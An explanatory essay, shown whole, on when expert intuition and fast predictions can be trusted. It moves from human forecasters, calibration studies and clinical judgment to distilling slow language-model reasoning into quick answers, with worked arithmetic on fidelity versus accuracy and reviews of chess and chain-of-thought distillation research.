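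Even so, it is the best available evidence on political forecasts over such a long time, and it counts against the claim that they must all fail. It is also closer to a test of quick judgment than the later tournament was. Most forecasters answered the nuclear questions in about an hour, at roughly a minute per country, so the specialists must have relied mainly on what they already knew. The study therefore doesn't show how well they would have done with much more time to think.

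### Predicting one person's life

Experts' forecasts show indirectly how predictable something is. A more direct test is to give many researchers the same data, let them use any method, and see how well the best of them can predict it. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) did this for individual lives in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*.

The researchers used data from the Fragile Families study, which had followed several thousand American children from birth. The data covered 4,242 families, with almost 13,000 variables for each, collected between the child's birth and age nine. Teams had to predict six outcomes for when the child was 15, including the child's school grades, the household's material hardship, and whether the family had been evicted. They saw the outcomes for half the families and predicted them for the rest. A total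 of 160 teams submitted valid predictions, and many used machine learning.

None of them did well. Salganik and colleagues measured how much each model reduced the squared error, compared with predicting the average for everyone. The best models reduced it by about 20% for grades and material hardship and by only about 5% for the other four outcomes. A model that achieves 20% for grades can identify which of two children has the higher grades about 65% of the time. A simple regression with four variables, such as the mother's education, was almost as good as the best of the 160. The teams' errors also depended much more on the family than on the method, and elaborate and simple models tended to be wrong about the same children.

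The failure of all 160 teams is a much stronger sign of unpredictability than the failure of a group of experts. It doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, the models were tested on families they hadn't been trained on, and so many teams are unlikely to have all missed an easy pattern. But it can't show that lives are unpredictable in principle. The survey recorded many variables but still left things out, and about 2,000 training families are too few for any method to reliably find thousands of weak relationships.

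To find out what was missing, some of the same researchers held long interviews with 40 of the families. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) divides a model's errors into two parts. Learning error arises because the model hasn't found the best rule for the variables it has, and more families or better methods would reduce it. Irreducible error would remain even with the best rule, because the variables don't contain what matters. Some of it comes from things the survey never asked about or measured badly, which better questions could help with. Some comes from events that happened after the child was nine, which no survey at that age could have recorded.

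The interviews are good evidence that such causes exist, but they don't reliably show how much each contributes, because everyone already knew how the child had turned out and people can usually find an event that seems to explain a known result. Lundberg and colleagues conclude more generally that we should expect many life outcomes to be hard to predict, even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

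The psychologists, social workers and parole boards in Meehl's comparisons may have predicted worse than a formula, but on some of these tasks the formula also predicted poorly. This partly excuses their failures. It is also a reason to doubt confident intuitions about how a particular child will turn out.

### AI forecasters

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before, according to *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026). Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The gap had been similarly small that spring, but a year earlier it was 20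 points.

Contests like these are an unusually clean test of an AI model because nobody knows the answers when the model makes its predictions, so the answers can't be in its training data. The results also confirm that public information contains valid cues about events a few months ahead, since two very different kinds of forecaster can use it successfully.

These results don't show how close the professionals or the bots are to the best possible forecast. The two groups may have scored about the same because both are near the limit of what anyone could predict, or because the bots were still improving and happened to match the professionals at the time. The next few years should help settle which explanation is right. If AI models keep improving at other things but their forecasting scores stop rising, that would be better evidence that the environment limits prediction than Tetlock's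 experts could provide.

The contests also cover only a small part of what people want to know about the future. Their questions must have clear answers within a few months, which rules out most of the long-term consequences of a war, a law or an invention. A good score is therefore only weak evidence that someone can forecast decades ahead.

Forecasts of rare disasters are even harder to test. In 1997, Tetlock also asked his forecasters how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. On average, the specialists in nuclear weapons gave a 5% chance for the next 10 years, and the other forecasters gave 13%. No one used a nuclear weapon in that time, so the specialists earned the better score. They would have earned the worse one if someone had, and a single decade can't show which group was closer to the truth. The two groups nearly agreed on the chance over 100 years,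 at 40% and 42%, but those forecasts can't be fully scored until 2097.

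## Why confidence does not show whether an intuition is skilled

Kahneman stayed sure of his judgments of officer candidates even after the results had shown that the judgments were nearly worthless. Kahneman and Klein concluded that people cannot feel the difference between skilled and unskilled intuitions, so we cannot decide whether to trust an expert by asking how sure she is. Both kinds of intuition come from memory, usually as a single answer, and the person has no way to know what produced it.

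### An easier question in place of a hard one

Julie is about to graduate from university, and she could read fluently at the age of four. What is her grade point average? Kahneman and Klein report that most people who think about this question immediately have a high number in mind, about as impressive for a student as reading at four is for a child. They have judged how precocious she was and converted that judgment into a grade, rather than actually predicting her grades. This is attribute substitution, in which a person answers an easier question instead of a hard one without noticing.

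How far the prediction should move back towards the average depends on how closely early reading is related to university grades. Suppose the correlation is 0.3, and grades average 3.0 out of 4.0 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Suppose also that Julie's early reading was two standard deviations above average, which puts her ahead of about 98% of children. Someone who simply matches her reading to an equally impressive grade will predict 3.8. The best prediction is

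3.0 + 0.3 × (2 × 0.4) = 3.24,

which would put her ahead of only about 73% of students. If the correlation were zero, the best guess would be 3.0, and only a perfect correlation would justify 3.8. Even 3.24 is a rough estimate. If reading and grades follow bell curves, about 7% of students with Julie's reading history would reach 3.8.

Early experiments in the heuristics and biases tradition tested whether people make this switch. In one, statistics students read descriptions of trainee teachers, each based on a single practice lesson. Some students rated the lesson, and others predicted how good the teacher would be five years later. A lot can happen in five years, so the predictions should have been much closer to the average than the ratings, but the two sets were about equally extreme.

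In another experiment, people predicted students' grades from a test of mental concentration. The experimenters warned them that a student's score could change a lot with mood or lack of sleep. Their predictions were still almost as extreme as those of people who only converted a student's class rank into a grade. A third group, who predicted grades from a test of sense of humour, moved their predictions towards the average, but only as far as a correlation of about 0.7 between the test and grades would justify.

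Experienced professionals make the same mistake. Assessors on an Israeli army selection board knew that their ratings correlated only weakly with later performance (about 0.2 to 0.4), so the grades they predicted for officer school should have varied less than half as much as the real ones. Their predictions varied about as much as the real grades, except that they predicted too few failures. Kahneman and Klein also mention baseball scouts, who had plenty of chances to learn which players succeed but were still too impressed by a player's appearance.

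People may also fail to notice what influenced their answers. Suppose one group is asked whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, and another group is asked the same question about $30,000. Both groups then estimate the average price. Kahneman and Klein expect the first group's estimates to be about $35,000 higher. The larger number makes people think of Mercedes and BMWs, while the smaller one makes them think of Volkswagens. People are usually quite confident in such estimates and deny that the number in the question affected them.

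Answering an easier question in place of a hard one is a mental shortcut that can work well if the two answers are closely related. But the easier question comes to mind just as readily when they are only weakly related.

### Why a coherent story inspires confidence

Kahneman's illusion of validity is the unjustified confidence that often accompanies intuitive judgments. In the McKinsey interview, he said that people feel confident when they can construct a simple and coherent story, whether or not it is grounded in reality. Weak evidence can therefore inspire great confidence if it all points the same way, even if this is only because the same information is repeated.

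For example, suppose two aptitude tests each correlate at 0.5 with university grades. If the tests are unrelated, a formula that uses both will correlate at 0.71 with grades. If the tests measure nearly the same thing and correlate at 0.8 with each other, the formula will reach only 0.53, hardly better than one test alone. But a student's scores on the two similar tests will usually agree, so they will seem to give a clearer picture of the student.

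In another early experiment, people predicted grades from pairs of tests like these. The experimenters told them that all the tests predicted grades equally well, but that the tests in one pair were highly correlated and those in the other were not. People were more confident when they used the correlated pair, although the uncorrelated pair allowed better predictions. People also tend to be most confident when they predict outstanding success, but these predictions are among the most likely to be badly wrong if people have not moved them far enough towards the average.

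People are often right to become more confident when pieces of evidence agree, but they should also consider whether those pieces are independent. If an infant has three signs of infection that have little else in common, a nurse should worry more than if there were only one. An interviewer who notes that a candidate is articulate, poised and persuasive may be counting one observation three times. Kahneman recommended that executives check whether their information comes from several sources or from one source repeated in different ways.

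Kahneman and Klein also warn that people present overconfident judgments too assertively, and that others then believe those judgments more than they should. In the interview, Klein said that by the time executives reach high levels, they are good at making others confident in their judgment, even without a strong basis for it.

### How well professionals judge their own accuracy

Weather forecasters do unusually well in studies of calibration. Murphy and Winkler (1974), in *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*, studied four forecasters in Denver who had an average of 26 years' experience. Two of them gave a range that they thought had a 50% chance of containing the day's high or low temperature, and a wider range that they thought had a 75% chance. The temperature fell within these ranges almost exactly 50% and 75% of the time.

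The other two forecasters had to use ranges 5 or 9 degrees Fahrenheit wide and say how likely the temperature was to fall inside. They were considerably overconfident. With only two people in each group, the difference may have come from the forecasters rather than the tasks. But the result suggests that good calibration may depend on the form of the question, even for someone who has forecast the weather for decades.

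In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) checked 169,163 forecasts for 42 places in the United States. Forecasts for the next few days were well calibrated between 40% and 90%, but not below 40%. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. The software may be partly responsible, because forecasters changed the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program then adjusted the probability. Still, the forecasters' work seems to have improved calibration overall. The computer's forecasts for more than six days ahead, which they rarely changed, were much worse calibrated.

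Most people are less well calibrated than weather forecasters. Daily Speculations' *Calibration of Probabilities* (2023) reproduces the summary of a 1981 research review, which found that people were overconfident in most tasks, especially difficult ones. When people gave ranges that should have missed the true value only 2% of the time, the ranges missed it 20% to 50% of the time.

Physicians can be almost as sure of a wrong diagnosis as of a right one. In one experiment, 118 American general internists diagnosed four written cases online. They were right about 55% of the time on the two easier cases and 6% of the time on the two harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. More confident physicians also asked for fewer additional tests, which made them less likely to discover a mistake. Four cases are too few to show how often physicians are this overconfident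 in practice, especially if the hard ones were unusually misleading.

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) is the largest study of this kind in national security. It covers 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 countries, who judged the probability that various statements were true. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Almost all the officials (96%) would have done better if they had been less certain in every answer. Members of the public who took one of the same surveys online were about as overconfident, so the officials' experience does not seem to have helped.

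The choice of questions may explain some of this overconfidence. One question was whether NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. If the researchers preferred facts that surprise people, even someone who is normally well calibrated would have looked overconfident. The officials were also answering a survey quickly, not preparing an assessment for a government. An earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts found that the analysts were underconfident. The survey is therefore good evidence that officials' first impressions can be badly overconfident, but weaker evidence about their finished work.

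Two minutes of training significantly reduced the officials' overconfidence, but it is less clear how widely such training helps. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) trained people to state probabilities more accurately and found that the improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others.

### Skill in some tasks and not in others

Auditors' expertise is fractionated, meaning that they may judge unpaid bills well but miss signs of fraud. This may be because the two tasks offer different chances to learn. Customers eventually pay or don't, so an auditor can find out whether her estimate was right. But people who commit fraud try to hide it, so she may never learn about the cases she missed. After thirty years in the job, she could therefore be an expert on unpaid bills but little better than a novice at detecting fraud.

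Financial analysts have a similar problem. Kahneman and Klein say that an analyst may be skilled at judging whether a firm will succeed commercially but unable to tell whether its shares are underpriced. To judge the shares, she must know something that the market has not already included in the price. If she instead answers the easier question of whether this is a good company, the attribute substitution may be especially hard to notice because she has real expertise on that question.

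Fractionated expertise makes it hard for anyone to see where a professional's skill ends. The analyst and her clients have seen her make good judgments about companies. When she judges the share price, she has the same job title and experience, and she may sound just as knowledgeable.

### Do experts notice when they are out of their depth?

Kahneman and Klein agreed about fractionated expertise but had different experts in mind. Klein was thinking of people who do the same job every day and sometimes meet an unfamiliar case. Some physicians, for example, realise that a patient's symptoms do not fit any disease they know and deliberately search for the diagnosis. The fire officer who ordered his crew out before the floor collapsed had also recognised an anomaly.

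Klein also found that weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically resist requests for judgments outside their field. A structural engineer, for example, knows that some questions need a chemical engineer, or a structural engineer who works with other materials. Kahneman and Klein think people learn the limits of their expertise in professions with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes.

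Kahneman was more interested in professionals who apply their knowledge to tasks it does not suit, such as a psychotherapist who handles sessions well and therefore feels able to predict a patient's distant future. He thought that this fractionated expertise partly explains the illusion of validity.

These accounts are compatible, because noticing that a case is strange is different from noticing that one's own intuition is unreliable. The fire officer compared a house fire with many others he had seen. To doubt a long-term prediction in the same way, the therapist would need to have seen how such predictions turn out. The patient may not seem unusual, so even someone who is good at recognising anomalies might get no warning.

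Kahneman and Klein disagree about how often professionals lack skill partly because they disagree about which tasks are typical, and neither had a representative sample. To settle this, researchers would need to choose professional judgments at random, including some outside each person's usual work. Before anyone knew the outcome, they would record how confident each professional was and whether she wanted to consult someone else. Klein would be right about a profession if its members usually hesitated in the cases they got wrong and seldom hesitated otherwise, and Kahneman would be right if they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

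Existing studies do not settle the question. Klein's interviews mostly concern memorable incidents, which may be the ones in which somebody noticed the danger. Grove and his colleagues left out studies in which clinicians could decline difficult cases, though those studies might have shown whether clinicians know which ones to decline. The experiment with the 118 internists comes closer and mostly favours Kahneman, because the internists got nearly all the hard diagnoses wrong but were only slightly less confident about them. However, they asked for more reference materials in the harder cases, so they may have had some sense that they needed help. They also worked from written descriptions, and a physician who can see the patient may be better at noticing that something does not fit.

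### When confidence is informative

Confidence is clearly useful in some tasks. When The Weather Channel gave a 70% chance of rain for the next day, the actual chance was roughly 70%. Kahneman and Klein claim only that the correlation between confidence and accuracy "is not consistently high".

Confidence can also be informative when it is much too high. *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 2009) reports that physicians treating patients with possible pneumonia overestimated the risk but were sensitive to which symptoms were better predictors of the disease. A clinic can use a physician's estimates to decide whom to examine first, even if every estimate is too high, as long as the patients she worries about most are the most likely to be ill.

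The national security officials' answers also contained some information, since the statements they thought 90% likely were true much more often than those they thought 10% likely. But the information was small compared with their confidence. On the statements they rated at 90%, their Brier score would have been about 0.35, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time. If they had instead said 57%, the share that were true, they would have scored about 0.245, only slightly better than saying 50%.

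Such corrections require a record of how sure the expert was and what happened, with enough cases to show how often she is right when she says she is 90% sure. The record applies only to the kind of task it covers, so an analyst's good calibration on company sales is weak evidence of good calibration on share prices. A record is easiest to build where feedback is prompt and clear, which is also where the expert has the best chance to become skilled.

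If nobody has recorded how often an expert is right, Kahneman and Klein advise ignoring her confidence and considering how predictable the environment is and what chance she has had to learn it. This is a good way to decide whether to trust a nurse's intuitions about infections in general. But it gives the same answer for every infant on her ward, and she will be surer about some than others. Once her hospital has found that her stronger suspicions are right more often, it should act on those first.

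## From human experts to distilled models

A hospital can test a nurse's suspicions because it eventually finds out which infants fell ill. Engineers who distil a model usually compare its answers with those of the slow process instead. They can do this immediately and without knowing the right answers, but the comparison only tests how well the model copies the slow process.

Researchers have compared distillation to the way people learn skills. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) compare it to learning the drive to work, which takes conscious effort the first time and very little once the driver knows the route. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) use the example of a learner driver, and add that people who do things automatically can make more mistakes when conditions vary. These comparisons don't establish when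 to trust the automatic response. Kahneman and Klein answered that question for people, but they did not claim that their answer extends to models, which is an inference from their article.

### Cues, practice and feedback

A nurse's cues are things she can observe about an infant, while a distilled model's cues are whatever it can extract from the question in a quick pass. In the earlier example of the hundred-page engineering design, if the woman reaches her conclusion by noticing a weak joint on page 60, the same cue is available to the fast model. If she phones the supplier and learns that similar joints have failed elsewhere, the model may not have that cue, because the design doesn't mention those failures.

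Intuition can also fail when the question contains everything needed to work out the answer. Most people can't see the answer to 17 × 24 at a glance, for example, even though the two numbers determine it. Kahneman and Klein's first condition concerns whether the environment contains the necessary information. With a model, we must also ask whether a quick pass is long enough to use that information, and their article offers less guidance on that.

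The slow process also has to be consistent. Suppose it answers yes-or-no questions and gives its usual answer to each one nine times out of ten. A fast model that always predicted the usual answer would still match only 90% of the slow process's runs.

For a distilled model, the equivalent of practice is the number and variety of its training examples. Engineers can often produce far more examples than any nurse will see in her career, but variety still matters, as it did for the fire chiefs who had never dealt with burning oil tanks. Filtering the data can reduce that variety. For some tasks, Yu and colleagues kept only the questions on which repeated runs of the slow process agreed. This removes many wrong answers, but probably also many of the hardest questions. Like a manager who has only ever hired high scorers, the model then gets no experience of the cases that were left out.

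In distillation, the feedback is a comparison of the model's answer with the slow process's answer. By Kahneman and Klein's standard, this feedback is almost ideal, since it follows every attempt and makes clear what the slow process concluded. But it doesn't show whether that conclusion was true, just as a teacher's praise for a medical student's bloodletting didn't show whether the treatment worked.

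The point about feedback is the one that applies most surely to distilled models, because it follows from how they are trained and needs no analogy with people. The analogy is weakest for practice. A model may need many more or many fewer examples than a person, so figures from human learning can't be applied to models.

The slow answer must therefore meet two requirements. First, a model with that much time and training must be able to predict it from the question. This requirement replaces both conditions for human experts. Second, the answer must be right, which was not a separate condition for human experts.

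### The conditions for relying on an algorithm

Kahneman and Klein give five conditions for replacing a person's judgment with a formula. A distilled model also replaces a person's judgment, so the same conditions are a useful check on it. The table compares a distilled model with a formula for approving loans.

| Condition | Loan formula | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|
| The list of variables is adequate | The lender chooses facts about the borrower | Nobody writes a list, so engineers must ask whether the question contains what the slow process used |
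| The outcome is measurable and reliable | The borrower repays or defaults | The slow answer is easy to record, but it is a judgment and not an outcome |
| There are many similar cases | Past loans | Engineers can make more by running the slow process again |
| The benefit justifies the cost | Records already exist | Slow answers may be expensive, but each quick answer afterwards is cheap |
| Conditions are unlikely to change | A recession may change who defaults | The model may keep giving answers that were right when the training data was made |

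Distillation has its clearest advantage on the third condition, because a computer can keep working through new questions, while a parole board can't create more parolees to learn from.

The second condition is the most likely to mislead. A slow process that consistently follows a mistaken rule may be very easy to predict, so a distilled model could have high fidelity to it and still be wrong. The lens model studies that scored doctors against another doctor's opinion have the same weakness.

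### Copying an answer and getting it right

Suppose a slow process answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right, so its target accuracy is 90%. The fast model gives the same answer on 950 questions, so its fidelity is 95%. We can't tell from these two figures how many questions the model gets right, because that depends on how many of the 50 differences are on questions the slow process got right.

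If all 50 differences fall on questions the slow process got right, the model gets those 50 wrong and scores 850. If they all fall on questions the slow process got wrong, the model gets them right, since there are only two possible answers, and it scores 950. If the differences are unrelated to the slow process's mistakes, 5% of its 900 right answers become wrong and 5% of its 100 wrong answers become right. The model then scores 900 − 45 + 5 = 860.

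In general, if *f* is fidelity, *a* is target accuracy, and *x* is the share of all questions on which the slow process is wrong and the model differs from it,

model accuracy = *a* − (1 − *f*) + 2*x*.

Here *x* ranges from 0 to 5%, so the model is right between 85% and 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, *x* is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%, and the model is right 86% of the time.

The model's accuracy can therefore differ from the slow process's by at most the share of questions on which they disagree. A high-fidelity model is about as accurate as the slow process, however accurate that is. If the slow process is right 60% of the time, a model with 99% fidelity to it will be right between 59% and 61% of the time.

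Independence is a convenient assumption but probably unrealistic, because a quick model is likely to disagree with the slow process mainly on hard questions. If the slow process was often wrong on these, the model's accuracy will be above 86%. If the slow process got them right through long effort that the model can't reproduce, the model's accuracy will be closer to 85%. When a question has more than two possible answers, the model can also replace one wrong answer with another, so disagreeing helps less. We can find out which case applies only by testing the model and the slow process on questions with known answers.

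When the right answers are available, engineers can train a model on them as well as on a teacher's outputs. In *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, He, Yen and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. They found that a larger teacher model's best guess matched the real text less often when the teacher was less certain. They therefore had the small model copy the teacher only where the teacher was confident, and learn from the text itself elsewhere. With one teacher, this improved average reasoning scores by 71% over training on the text alone, but lowered factual recall by about one percentage point. The method requires a text that supplies the right word, and nobody has a similar text for the largest risk in a new engineering design.

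### Predicting careful human judgments

Ought, a research organisation, made an early attempt to train fast models to predict people's careful judgments. It wanted the predictions to be well calibrated and the models to recognise when a question was unlike anything in their training. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* describes the project as a simplified test of the distillation step in iterated amplification, because the first slow process in that scheme is a person thinking. Ought estimated that a single careful judgment could take five hours, and at that rate a million would take about 2,500 years of full-time work.

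Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, therefore tried to make do with a few slow judgments and many quick ones. More than 800 volunteers gave about 25,000 judgments on two tasks. In one, they gave the probability that a quantity was below a certain figure, such as that a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. They answered within 15 seconds, could revise their answer during the next minute, and then had three more minutes to finalize it. In the other task, they judged whether a politician's statement was true, and they had more time and could search the web.

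The algorithms had to predict each person's final probability. Evans and colleagues measured the average squared error, as in a Brier score, but against the person's answer instead of the truth. On the estimation questions, the best algorithm's error was 0.098, compared with 0.138 for a program that always predicted 50%. On the political statements, the errors were 0.123 and 0.137, so the algorithm was only slightly better than the constant guess.

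Even this modest success doesn't show that a model could learn to answer new questions. The best algorithm pooled other people's judgments of the same question and didn't use the question's content. It would have been useless on questions that nobody had answered yet, which are the ones a distilled model is supposed to help with.

Evans and colleagues blamed their data, which had fewer than 2,500 questions in each task, too few for an algorithm to learn from the wording which ones people would find hard. The extra time also changed people's answers less than the researchers had hoped, and differences between people were hard to separate from noise. So the experiment is weak evidence that careful judgments are unpredictable, and better evidence that a few thousand examples were not enough for the methods of 2018. Current language models start with far more knowledge of the world and might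 do much better with the same data.

Another problem with the political task was that the volunteers could look things up, but the algorithms had no access to what the volunteers found. More examples of the same kind would not fully make up for the missing information.

One of the comparisons also shows that predicting the truth can give low fidelity to people's judgments. Evans and colleagues calculated the error of an imaginary predictor that always predicted that people would give the true answer with complete confidence. On the estimation questions its error was 0.216, much worse than always guessing 50%, because people were often unsure. If someone gives a true statement a 55% chance, a prediction of 100% has a squared error of about 0.2, while a prediction of 50% has almost none. To imitate these people accurately, a model would have had to learn how unsure they were as well as what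 they knew.

### Chess without search

Chess programs can produce enough slow answers to avoid the shortage of examples. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine. Stockfish evaluates a move by searching through possible continuations. They took positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish spend a twentieth of a second on every legal move. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations. One computer working through them in sequence would have taken about 24 years.

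They then trained a neural network with 270 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to predict the evaluations. The network rates every legal move and picks the highest-rated one, without looking ahead. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 99.8% for Stockfish. Fewer than 2% of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so the network could not have just memorised the solutions.

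In fast games against people online, the network reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs its rating was only 2299, while Stockfish, with the same time per move as in the training data, reached 2713. The usual rating formula predicts that the network would score less than one point in ten against Stockfish. The rating against people may overstate the network's strength, partly because people tend to resign lost positions that a program would play on. I think the comparison with Stockfish is more informative, because the network was meant to reproduce Stockfish.

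The number of examples clearly mattered. When Ruoss and colleagues trained on only 10,000 games, their larger networks began to fit accidental features of those games, but the problem disappeared with 100,000. The number of layers mattered too. A network processes its input one layer at a time, so more layers allow a longer chain of computation. Among small networks of equal size, those with two or four layers solved at most about half the puzzles, while those with eight or more solved about 80%. Going from 16 to 32 layers brought no further gain.

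Two of the network's weaknesses came from missing information. A chess game can end in a draw if the same position occurs three times. Stockfish receives the earlier moves, but the network receives little beyond the current position, so it can't detect that a repetition is coming. More training on single positions can't fix this. Ruoss and colleagues added a separate check for moves that would immediately complete a third repetition, but the network still couldn't plan ahead to avoid being forced into one.

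The other weakness came from information the researchers left out of the training answers. Stockfish's slow search had worked out how to finish the game, but they recorded every forced win as a 100% chance of winning, whether it took three moves or five, so the network wasn't trained to prefer the quicker win. It sometimes switched between winning plans until it drew or lost, and in such positions the researchers had to let Stockfish choose the move.

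A smaller version of the network chose Stockfish's preferred move only 63% of the time, although it solved 83% of a set of puzzles. In many positions several moves are about equally good, so choosing a different one makes little difference. Counting disagreements can therefore make a distilled model look worse than it is when a question has more than one good answer.

### Where distillation worked and where it didn't

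Language models offer a wider range of slow processes to copy. Yu and colleagues used four methods that make Llama-2-70B-chat, a model from Meta, take longer to answer. The model could rephrase the question before answering, rewrite the question to remove irrelevant or biased material, judge a reply by several criteria separately and combine the scores, or write out its reasoning step by step. The researchers collected the final answers, discarded the intermediate text, and trained the same model to give those answers directly.

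The table shows how often the answers were right or, for judging replies, how often they agreed with human judges.

| Task | Slow method | Quick answers before | Slow answers | Quick answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | Rephrasing | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Tracking coin flips | Rephrasing | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Trivia with a misleading hint | Removing bias | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
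| Choosing the better of two replies | Separate criteria | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
| School mathematics | Written steps | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

Where distillation worked, it greatly reduced the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model produces one at a time. To choose between two replies, the slow method generated about 2,100 tokens, while the distilled model needed four.

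On last letters, the distilled model was right more than twice as often as the slow method it copied. The two could have agreed on at most 46.5% of the questions, the 44.5% that the slow method got right plus the 2% that the distilled model got wrong. The distilled model probably did better mainly because the slow method's errors were scattered. Yu and colleagues ran the slow method eight times on each question and trained on the most common answer. Without that filter, the distilled model still reached 87.5%, far above a single run of the slow method. Training can average out random errors, but not an error that the slow method makes every time.

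The slow method also accounts for only part of the improvement. When the researchers trained the model on its own quick answers, selected with the same filter, accuracy on last letters rose from 30% to 69.5%. More than half of the improvement may therefore have come from the filter and from practice with this kind of question. On coin flips, the same training produced no gain, so the slow method seems to have been essential there.

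School mathematics is the clear failure. The model more likely failed because the final answers gave it too little help in learning multi-step calculations than because it had too few examples or too many wrong ones. It had 7,461 examples, while at most 200 were enough for last letters. The answers it trained on were right 57% of the time, so a faithful copy should have scored far above 7%.

### Too many steps for one pass

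Suppose a shop buys 14 boxes of 12 pencils and sells 95 pencils. Finding how many are left requires multiplying to get 168 before subtracting 95. A language model that writes "168" can read it back before continuing, but a model that must answer immediately has to do both calculations inside its layers.

The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) explains why writing helps. The model runs through all its layers again for each new token, and the text serves as an external memory for intermediate results. In some experiments, models solved complex problems while writing only dots, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from the extra computation rather than the words.

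Even two steps of reasoning can be too many for a language model to do in one pass. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers taught four models invented facts and then asked questions that required combining two of them. For example, a model might learn who a fictional woman's husband is and, separately, where he was born, and then be asked where her husband was born. The models recalled each fact perfectly and did well when they could write out their reasoning. When they couldn't, they did no better than chance, which suggests they hadn't learned to combine the facts in one pass.

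An extreme case shows why a task can be hard to learn from final answers. Imagine a long string of random zeros and ones. The task is to say whether the number of ones in eight particular places is even or odd, without being told which places matter. Those eight digits determine the answer, but any seven of them give no clue to it, because the eighth can still make the total even or odd. Each digit therefore has zero correlation with the answer. A regression of the kind used in lens model studies would make the environment look unpredictable, although anyone who knows the rule can predict the answer perfectly.

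Written steps break this problem into smaller ones. If the training data includes a running result after each relevant digit, each step depends only on the previous result and one new digit. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that a simplified network can first learn the task with the steps written out, then learn to answer directly as training removes the steps one at a time. Learning the task from final answers alone is computationally hard. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves a related result with a faster schedule, in which the number of stages grows only with the logarithm of the number of relevant digits, so sixteen digits need four stages. Blank tokens replace the missing steps, which leaves the network some room for intermediate work.

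So a quick pass may be able to produce an answer even when ordinary training fails to teach the network how. Tsilivis and colleagues also tested this by having networks keep a running total on a clock face. Each network received a starting number and up to 25 more to add, and had to give the final position. Training on final answers alone failed on such tasks, but starting with the intermediate steps and gradually removing them could succeed. Success was least likely when the clock had a prime number of hours. Wide networks with few layers did better than narrow, deep ones of the same size, so the networks probably weren't performing one addition per layer. They seem to have learned shortcuts, which were less reliable on unfamiliar inputs.

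Tsilivis and colleagues define internalisation as successful only if the new fast program gives the same answer as the slow one on every possible input, a fidelity of 100%, and does so in less time. As they note, the definition doesn't include any measure of task performance, so a fast program could meet it while reproducing a slow program that is always wrong.

### Recent attempts to leave out the reasoning

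By 2026, small language models could do school mathematics quite well without long reasoning. In *Masked Self-Distillation*, Kalwar, Palod and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-4B, an open model that can answer with or without writing out long reasoning first. On the set of mathematics problems on which distillation had failed in 2024, it scored 94% with reasoning and 86% without. The researchers trained the non-reasoning mode to respond as though it had already seen the reasoning. Its score rose to about 92%, and it used about an eighth as many tokens as the reasoning mode.

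This is a large improvement on 7%, but the comparison is uneven. The 2024 model had to answer almost immediately, in about 18 tokens. The newer one wrote out a solution of nearly 300 tokens, which left out most of the deliberation but kept some of the steps.

Kalwar and colleagues also tried graph colouring, in which the model must give each point in a network one of a few colours so that no two connected points match. The slow mode solved 92% of these puzzles and the quick mode 29%. After training to leave out all of the reasoning, the model solved 12%, even less than the quick mode. When it had to leave out only 30% to 70% of the reasoning, it solved about 96% to 97%, more than the slow mode. They concluded that the model couldn't fully absorb the reasoning for this task and still needed some written steps.

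Their own comparison with another training method casts doubt on that conclusion. When they used ordinary training on the puzzles and their solutions, the same model solved 88.7% of new puzzles of the same kind, again without any reasoning. So a quick pass could produce good answers, and the 12% must partly reflect the training method. However, the model's accuracy after ordinary training fell to 11% and 26% on two sets of harder graphs. It had apparently learned something useful about the puzzles it practised on, but not a general way of colouring graphs.

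Other evidence suggests that a model can sometimes give a good quick answer even when its usual one is poor. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, adjusted a model's internal state once, after it had processed the question and before it wrote anything. With the right adjustment, the model answered correctly in a short response more often than it did by writing out its reasoning. However, they built each adjustment from internal states recorded while the model reasoned about that same question, after testing which of those states led to the correct answer. The experiment therefore shows that the model could give a good quick answer with this help, but not that it could do so unaided.

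### What can be worked out in advance

Some slow reasoning repeats the same work on every case, and it should be possible to do that work just once. Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2026) tested this with written rules in *Reason Wide, Not Deep*. They did not retrain the model, so this was not distillation in the usual sense, but the test helps show which part of slow reasoning a model can skip when it answers quickly.

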